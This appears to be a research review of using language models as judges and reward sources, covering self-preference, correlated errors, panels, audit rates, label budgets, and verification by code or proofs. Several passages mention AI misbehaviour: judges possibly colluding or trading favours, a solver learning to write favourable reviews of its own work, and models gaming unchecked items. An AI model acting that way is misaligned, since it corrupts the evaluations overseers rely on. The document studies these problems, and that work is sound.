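Familiarity of style better explains bias in blind tests. A judge may like text that it finds predictable, as its own usually is. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in a single style, self-preference fell but did not disappear. The lack of bias towards unlabelled story ingredients also fits a preference for style, since every selector used the same prewritten sentences. However, Chae and colleagues count that result against familiarity, because a judge should still have found its own choices the most natural.

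Models may also learn from their training data both how to answer and which answers to prefer when judging. Chen and colleagues trained base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 200,000 conversations. Llama's self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. The companies' own chat versions of the two models, trained on different data, had biases of 6.1 and 7.6 points. The shared data probably made the two models' answers more alike, which gave each judge less basis for preferring its own. It could also have made the models' mistakes more alike.

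### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choice would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

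More accurate models shared a larger fraction of their errors, even when they came from different companies. The regression for the first leaderboard predicts that two models of average accuracy share about 60% of their errors, and two models one standard deviation above average share about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. One likely reason more accurate models share more errors is that the questions they still get wrong are misleading, and some may have incorrect answer keys.

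A tempting wrong option can make models agree even if they have little else in common. This may partly explain why models gave the same wrong answers in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) accounted for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question coincided. On its scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Across 38 models and ten tests, average agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs of models and 0.086 for the least similar. The agreement expected by chance depends on each model's overall error rate, so some of the agreement above chance probably comes from questions that are hard for every model.

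One study measured the similarity between models from text they had written on unrelated topics, by checking how much one model's text helped a compression program shorten another's. This measure predicted shared mistakes, while similarity in the meaning of the texts did not. A developer could use the method to choose judges without labelled questions, though the association was modest (a rank correlation of −0.22 between difference and shared error).

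Multiple-choice tests can also create agreement between models that is unrelated to knowledge. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern across 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. This pattern came mainly from one very small model, so it is unlikely to explain what Kim and colleagues found among hundreds of models.

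### Leniency without coordination

Shared mistakes inflate the scores a judge gives to weaker models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts any answer that matches its own. A weaker model answers 60 of those 80 correctly. It gets the other 20 questions wrong, as the judge does, and on 12 of them it gives the same wrong answer as the judge. The judge scores it at 72%, but its true accuracy is 60%.

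Suppose a judge model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and accepts only answers that match its own. A stronger model gets the same 80 right and ten more. The judge rejects those ten correct answers but accepts six of the model's ten wrong answers because it made the same mistakes, so the model scores 86% instead of 90%. If a weaker model scores 72% instead of its true 60%, the gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used the best model from each company as a judge. Judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, and some especially inflated the scores of models from their own company.

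Family favour was also strong in the medical study. Judges ranked answers from their own family, including their own, 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues did not separate a judge's favour for itself from its favour for its sibling, but their two averages together allow an estimate. Let $a$ be the advantage a judge gives its own answer, and $b$ the advantage it gives its sibling's, both compared with judges from other families. Then

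$$\frac{a+b}{2}=1.27,\qquad a-\frac{b}{7}=1.22,$$

because one of the seven outside judges in the main measure is the sibling. This gives $a\approx1.4$ and $b\approx1.2$. On average, a judge favoured its sibling's answers almost as much as its own, so most of the effect does not require a model to recognise itself.

Models in the same family may share training data, and one may have learned from another's output. In a 2025 paper, Dawei Li and others called a judge's bias towards models trained on its output "preference leakage". Researchers could isolate this bias by training two copies of one base model on the outputs of two different judges, then having both judges compare the copies. The family results are consistent with preference leakage, but similar style and shared training data could produce them without it.

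In the example, the judge overrates the weaker model because it shares that model's errors, which requires no cooperation between them. Deliberate leniency should depend on what information the judge has about the other model and on how the score will be used. The labels in Chae and colleagues' experiment offer some evidence against general solidarity between models. Eight of the ten judges gave a selection a lower score when it was labelled as coming from another language model than when it had no label. But the scores had no consequences for the other model, and the judges had nothing to gain. An experiment to test whether judges protect other models would have to vary the consequences of a bad score while keeping the answer the same. It could also test for an exchange of favours by varying whether the other model would later score the judge.

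### Panels of judges

The benefit of a panel depends on how often its members are wrong together. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of answers. In a simple model of correlation, all judges share a single verdict with probability $\rho$ and otherwise judge independently, which gives any two of them an error correlation of $\rho$. A majority of $N$ judges is then wrong with probability

$$0.2\,\rho+(1-\rho)\,B_N,$$

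where $B_N$ is the chance that most of $N$ independent judges are wrong.

| Number of judges | Independent errors | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 9.2% | 14.6% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 8% | 14% |

Begin and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.4 between traders from different model families and 0.7 between copies of one model. Correlations between judges may differ, but at these values three judges from different families would do about as well as an unlimited number of copies of one model, and five would do better. Going from five to nine judges would reduce error by about two percentage points if they came from different families, and by about one if they were copies.

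Panels dilute self-preference more effectively, because most of their judges come from a different family than the model that wrote the answer. With the estimates above, an answer that gains 1.4 positions when its own model is the sole judge would gain about 0.3 from the average of all eight medical judges, since $(1.4+1.2)/8\approx0.3$. Excluding judges from the same family as the model that wrote the answer would remove the rest. But different judges would then rate different models, and the organiser would have to correct for differences in strictness.

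Neither step removes a preference that all the judges share. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions higher on average, a larger effect than the average for self-preference. Some of the extra length was probably useful detail, but if all the models on a panel overvalue length, the panel will too.

### How much bias each remedy removes

The percentages below come from different models and measures, so they are only roughly comparable. The panel figure comes from the calculation above, not from an experiment.

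| Remedy | Bias before | Bias after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding model names, eight medical judges | 1.15 positions | 1.24 positions | None |
| One writing style, Llama 3.1 8B base | 18.7 points | 7.2 points | 61% |
| One writing style, Qwen2.5-7B chat | 8.4 points | 5.9 points | 30% |
| Judging five qualities separately, four models | – | – | 31.5% on average |
| Same training data, Llama 3.1 8B base | 10.5 points | 2.1 points | 80% |
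| Panel of eight, including the author's model | 1.4 positions | 0.3 positions | About 77% |
| Subtracting a statistical estimate | – | – | Not measured |

Hiding names is easy, but it doesn't hide style. Removing phrases such as "your own answer" from the judge's instructions is more useful, because they can create a bias that the judge would not otherwise have. Rewriting answers in one style works better but may change their content. Chen and colleagues used an automatic measure and found that the rewritten answers kept much the same meaning, but this measure could miss a small factual change that matters in medicine or law.

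Yang and colleagues had judges choose a winner separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. Most of the average reduction in bias came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three models improved by less than 20% on average. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict was unreliable because it sometimes increased self-preference, as both Yang and colleagues and Roytburg and colleagues found.

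Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose estimating each judge's self-preference and family preference from human scores, then subtracting them from its ratings. They did not test how much bias this leaves on new answers. A single correction per judge could easily be wrong, because the bias varied with the quality being graded. Llama 3 8B, for example, scored its own answers far too low on faithfulness to the source text. Raising all its scores for its own answers to compensate would overrate them on the other qualities.

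## Checks from outside the loop and how many are needed

If every judge on a panel makes the same mistake, only an outside check can detect it. Such checks are expensive or cover only some tasks, so the number needed matters. If the penalty for cheating is large, checking just one answer in twenty may deter it. About 200 expert labels give a rough estimate of a judge's accuracy. Cheating is harder to deter during training, because a common training method cancels the effect of a large penalty.

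### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if its result would stay the same even if the judgments of the models being scored changed. Suppose every model that now answers that 100! ends in 24 zeros switched to 20. A majority vote would change to 20 as well, but a program that computes 100! and counts the zeros at the end would still print 24.

Many checks are only partly independent. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, human experts scored 15 of the 54 software projects, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that the judge's 51.9% agreement on the full set therefore mostly measures its agreement with another model.

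An outside check can also depend on a model's judgment if a model translates the question into a form that can be checked. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must first turn the question into that statement. If a model does this and drops a condition, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. Similarly, a model that misses the second factor of 5 in 25 may write a checking program that counts only the multiples of 5 and prints 20. Running the program rules out arithmetic slips but doesn't test the model's method.

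| Check | Cost per item | Coverage | How a wrong answer can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Computing time, plus translation into formal language | Mathematics and some software | The formal statement differs from the question |
| Program tests | Low once someone has written the tests | Code, calculations, instructions such as word limits | The program handles the tested cases and fails on others |
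| Later events | Low, but the wait may be long | Forecasts | The wording is ambiguous, or a forecaster influences the event |
| Expert labels | High | Anything the experts understand | The answer persuades the expert |

These checks also differ in what a failure means. A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but in *JURY-RL* an answer can fail the proof check because it is wrong, the translation went wrong, or the system could not find a proof. Checks that rely on later events need someone impartial to decide what happened. On Polymarket, token holders decided disputed bets about real events, and some of them may have bet on the outcome.

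Expert labels cover the most tasks but are the hardest to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts assess models' answers to executive decision tasks, notes that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that annotator disagreement is a particular problem when evaluation must run continuously during training.

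### Spot checks without peer prediction

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) argues that when an organiser can check only some items, peer prediction makes those checks less effective. In its model, raters can either examine an item carefully, which takes effort, or glance at something irrelevant, such as an essay's length. For any payment rule that uses only the raters' reports and no prior knowledge of their signals, there are situations in which everyone earns more by reporting what they saw at a glance. The problem of raters grading by length is therefore not specific to the multi-task correction.

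Their alternative is to check each item with probability $p$ and pay the rater for matching a trusted grade. On unchecked items the rater receives a fixed amount, whatever she reported. If examining an item costs $c$, and an honest report earns $\Delta$ more than a glance when the organiser checks it, honesty pays once

$$p>\frac{c}{\Delta}.$$

The earlier rater example, in which 80% of items are good, careful raters are right 70% of the time, and looking costs 0.02, shows how much difference the fixed payment makes. If the organiser knows the true quality of each checked item, it can pay 1 when the rater's report matches that quality and deduct 1 when the rater's report on one item matches the true quality of a different item. An honest rater then expects $0.70-0.572=0.128$ from a check, and a rater who grades by length expects nothing. Checking 16% of items is enough to cover the cost of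 looking.

Suppose the organiser replaces the fixed payment with the multi-task correction. On unchecked items, raters who all grade by length earn 0.5 each, while honest raters earn 0.05. Honest grading earns more than grading by length only if the organiser checks at least 81% of items.

When spot checks are combined with a fixed payment, a rater's income does not depend on the other raters, so honesty is the best strategy whatever they report. Peer prediction adds a reward for going along with the group, which the checks must then outweigh. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that adding peer prediction never reduces the number of checks needed under any of the rules they knew of that require no prior knowledge. For some of these rules, the result holds only if the scoring formula is symmetric. They assume that payments cost the organiser nothing, as with course grades. They had used spot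 checks with fixed payments in a large class for three years and say the system worked well. They suggest that using the reports to choose which items to check, rather than choosing at random, might expose collusion with fewer checks.

### Audit rates

Suppose a false agreement gains a participant 1 if nobody checks it and costs 20 if somebody does. With a check rate of $q$, the expected gain is

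$$(1-q)\times1-q\times20=1-21q,$$

which is negative when the organiser checks more than 1 item in 21, or 4.8%. More generally, the rate must exceed $g/(g+L)$ for a gain of $g$ and a loss of $L$. If a check recognises only half of false agreements, the rate must double. Side bets can raise it much further. A voter who stands to win 100 from a false result and lose 20 if caught would be deterred only by a check rate above 83%.

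In training, the penalty is a negative reward, which makes the penalised answer less likely. If updates use the rewards as they are, the threshold is again 1 in 21, but the signal is noisy. When one in ten answers is checked, false agreement receives an average reward of −1.1, with a standard deviation of 6.3. It takes about 130 independent examples to put that average two standard errors below zero.

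GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which removes the effect of the penalty's size. In the example about 100!, the nine attempts that answer 20 each receive an advantage of +0.88 if nobody checks the question. If somebody checks it, each receives a reward of −20 and an advantage of −0.88. A penalty of 1 would have the same effect as a penalty of 20, so developers would have to check more than half of such questions to discourage the false answer. The training formula in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so it would preserve the penalty's size.

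A fixed payment for unchecked work doesn't carry over well to training either. If every attempt at a question gets the same reward, they all have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Spot checks with a fixed reward for the rest are therefore the same as ordinary training on a small labelled set. A human rater works carefully on unchecked items because she can't tell which ones they are. A model improves on them only if what it learns from the checked items generalises. If the checked questions are recognisable, for instance because they are all mathematics, the model may learn to be accurate only on those.

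### How many labels measure a judge

To estimate an accuracy of about $a$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, a developer needs roughly

$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,a(1-a)}{m^2}$$

randomly chosen items with correct labels. For a judge that is right about 85% of the time and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 196. Other goals need more:

| Goal, for a judge with about 85% accuracy | Labelled items |
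|---|---|
| Estimate accuracy to within 5 points | 196 |
| Estimate accuracy to within 2 points | About 1,225 |
| Estimate accuracy to within 1 point | About 4,900 |
| Estimate a change in accuracy to within 5 points | About 392 before and 392 after |
| Have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 1% of answers | 299 |

A developer who wants separate figures for law and medicine needs a full sample for each. Researchers tuned the judge in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* on 15 items. For a judge that is right 80% of the time, a sample of that size gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, even if none of its items were used for tuning.

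### Why repeated checks need fresh items

Labelled answers from before training can fail to reveal a later decline in the judge's accuracy. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the solver learned to write favourable reviews of its own work, and answers collected before training would not have included these reviews. Each check therefore needs labels for the current model's answers.

Reusing the same questions also inflates results, because developers keep whatever scores well. Suppose 20 versions of a judge are all 85% accurate but make mistakes on different items. On a single set of 196 items, the top scorer will score about 5 points too high by luck. Early stopping can produce the same error because it picks the highest-scoring of many saved models. If the labelled items are also used to compute rewards, the model may memorise their answers.

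Ten checks during a run, with 196 new items each, require 1,960 labels. More frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely. If each check has a 5% chance of signalling a decline that has not happened, ten independent checks have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. A developer could respond to an alarm by labelling a second fresh sample before deciding whether to stop the run.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few labels

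Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of cheap verdicts with a small number of labels. A judge grades $N$ answers that have no labels and $n$ that do. If $\tilde s_i$ is the judge's score for an answer and $s_i$ the true score, the estimate of the model's average score is

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}(s_i-\tilde s_i).$$

Suppose the judge accepts 78% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. On another 200 answers, it accepts 160 (80%) and experts accept 142 (71%), so its acceptance rate is 9 points too high. Subtracting 9 points from 78% gives a corrected estimate of 69%. Using the expert labels alone would give 71%, but the judge accepted a larger share of the 200 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better than average.

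The correction removes the judge's average bias, however large, but the number of labels it saves depends on how closely verdicts and labels correlate. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that with a correlation of $\rho$, no unbiased method of this type can make $n$ labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}.$$

They also prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the model answers correctly. Such a judge can therefore save at most half the labels, even with unlimited verdicts, and usually saves less. For example, if a model is right 85% of the time and the judge correctly grades 85% of both its right and its wrong answers, $\rho^2$ is 0.33. Measuring the model's accuracy to within 5 points would then take about 132 labels instead of 196.

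In tests on general-knowledge questions and chatbot conversations, judges could save more than half the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but not enough to exceed the limit for the strongest models. The limit is higher when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges could save up to three-quarters of the labels.

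Even a judge with high agreement needs the correction. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement could overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart. They also find that the bias can vary greatly between models, so developers must estimate it again for each one.

Another approach, in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), uses the judge's rates of accepting right and wrong answers to estimate how many answers are right. In the simplest version, if a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of wrong ones and 78% overall, then 80% of the answers are right. But if the judge actually accepts 40% of wrong answers, the true figure is 76%, so rates measured on an older model may give a wrong estimate.

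All these methods correct an average. They do not identify which verdicts are wrong, so a model trained on the individual verdicts will still learn the judge's mistakes.

### Letting a program or proof influence the reward

Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, changed how votes are counted. A small coding model turns each solution into a Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. Training is otherwise the same as in Zuo and colleagues' experiments. In the example about 100!, if three of the five attempts at 24 pass the check and no other attempt does, 24 wins by 17 votes to 9. If the coding model copies the faulty method into its programs, the wrong answer could win by a larger margin than before.

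These are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt:

| Model and test | Ordinary votes | Votes weighted by running code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 73.0 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 36.4 | 40.0 |

Weighted voting did better than ordinary voting in all 15 comparisons across models and tests. The gains were usually largest on hard questions, though a 5-point gain on AIME is only one and a half problems out of 30. Weighted voting could also save computation. With 16 solutions per question, it scored 20.0% on AIME and used 60% fewer tokens than ordinary voting with 64.

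Running code accounts for only part of the improvement. When the coding model judged solutions without running anything, the first model's AIME score was 18.3%, so half the gain came from a second model's judgment. The full check, with code execution, was right about 73% of the time, and giving extra votes to solutions that passed worked better than discarding all those that failed. With an even weaker coding model, the pseudo-labels became less stable than under ordinary voting.

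A stronger test used puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. A model translated each solution into logical constraints, which a solver then checked. Training with this check raised accuracy from 52.1% to 78.5%, whereas ordinary vote training lowered it to 48.6%. This suggests that an outside check can determine whether training improves or reduces accuracy, at least when a reliable solver exists. But the mathematics runs were about as short as those of Zuo and colleagues, too short to show whether the check prevents the collapse seen in longer training.

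*JURY-RL* gives the outside check more control over the reward. The majority vote only selects a candidate answer, and attempts that match it earn the reward if the system proves the answer in Lean. This takes one proof check per question instead of one per solution. If the check fails, a fallback penalises the majority answer and favours the more popular of the remaining answers. If nine attempts answer 20, five answer 24 and two answer 21, and the penalty's strength is set to 1, the rewards are −0.25, +0.40 and +0.12. The fallback helps here, but it would also push the model away from a correct majority answer if the system failed to prove it.

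On three open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, this method did better on mathematics than other methods that train without labels, and on single attempts it did about as well as training with ground truth. It also trained more stably. Part of that may be due to the fallback, which uses no outside information.

### Mixed systems in large laboratories

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek had experts score mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 and trained a verifier to predict those scores. But the verifier could predict the right score while inventing faults in the proof, so they also had experts grade its written analyses and trained a second model on those grades to judge the analyses. With the second model's grades added to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second model also measured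 that quality, so the increase is not independent evidence of improvement.

The verifier then supplied rewards for a model that writes proofs. As the proofs became harder to check, experts graded them using the verifier's analyses. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the experts. The verifier examined each proof many times, and further passes tested any faults it reported. A proof got full marks if no reported fault survived these tests, so a proof with a gap that every pass missed would be counted as correct. Shao and colleagues say that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment, but give no figure.

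The contest problems provide better evidence because experts marked the finished proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest. Training mostly on a model's verdicts can therefore produce real improvement if experts have trained the judge and occasionally check it. The paper does not compare the system with one that never had expert labels, so it cannot show how many labels were necessary.

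Moonshot's Kimi K2 model judges its own creative writing and open-ended answers by comparing them in pairs against written criteria. During training, the developers keep updating this judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They also run unit tests and use a separate check to catch false claims of having followed instructions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says the checkable tasks keep the judge's standards up to date as the model improves. This assumes that learning to recognise correct code also makes a model a better judge of stories, an assumption the report does not test.

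*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) relies on outside information even less for tasks that are hard to verify. The model grades its own work against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it to judge and answer at the same time, with only a small set of human annotations. Rules and test cases still supply the rewards for easily checked tasks. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores highly robust, but its account of the method includes no run without the human annotations or the checkable tasks.

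Other recent systems build the outside check into the scoring criteria. Yang and colleagues describe medical rewards that still depend on people, because patient records and written standards determine what the judge learns to reward. *Reward Engine* (2026) tests a reward on counterexamples, retests every repair on the accumulated cases, and then freezes the reward during use. Freezing it prevents the standard from drifting, but a model can still exploit any fault the counterexamples missed.

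The laboratories' papers therefore give little direct evidence that outside checks keep these systems stable. The systems also have carefully written criteria, human examples and large, varied sets of tasks, any of which might help. Debate training stayed near its peak accuracy without an answer key, so an outside check during training is not always necessary for stability. To isolate the effect of outside checks, a laboratory could train two copies of a system such as Kimi K2, stop using checkable tasks to update one copy's judge, and have experts grade fresh samples of both copies' open-ended answers over several thousand updates.
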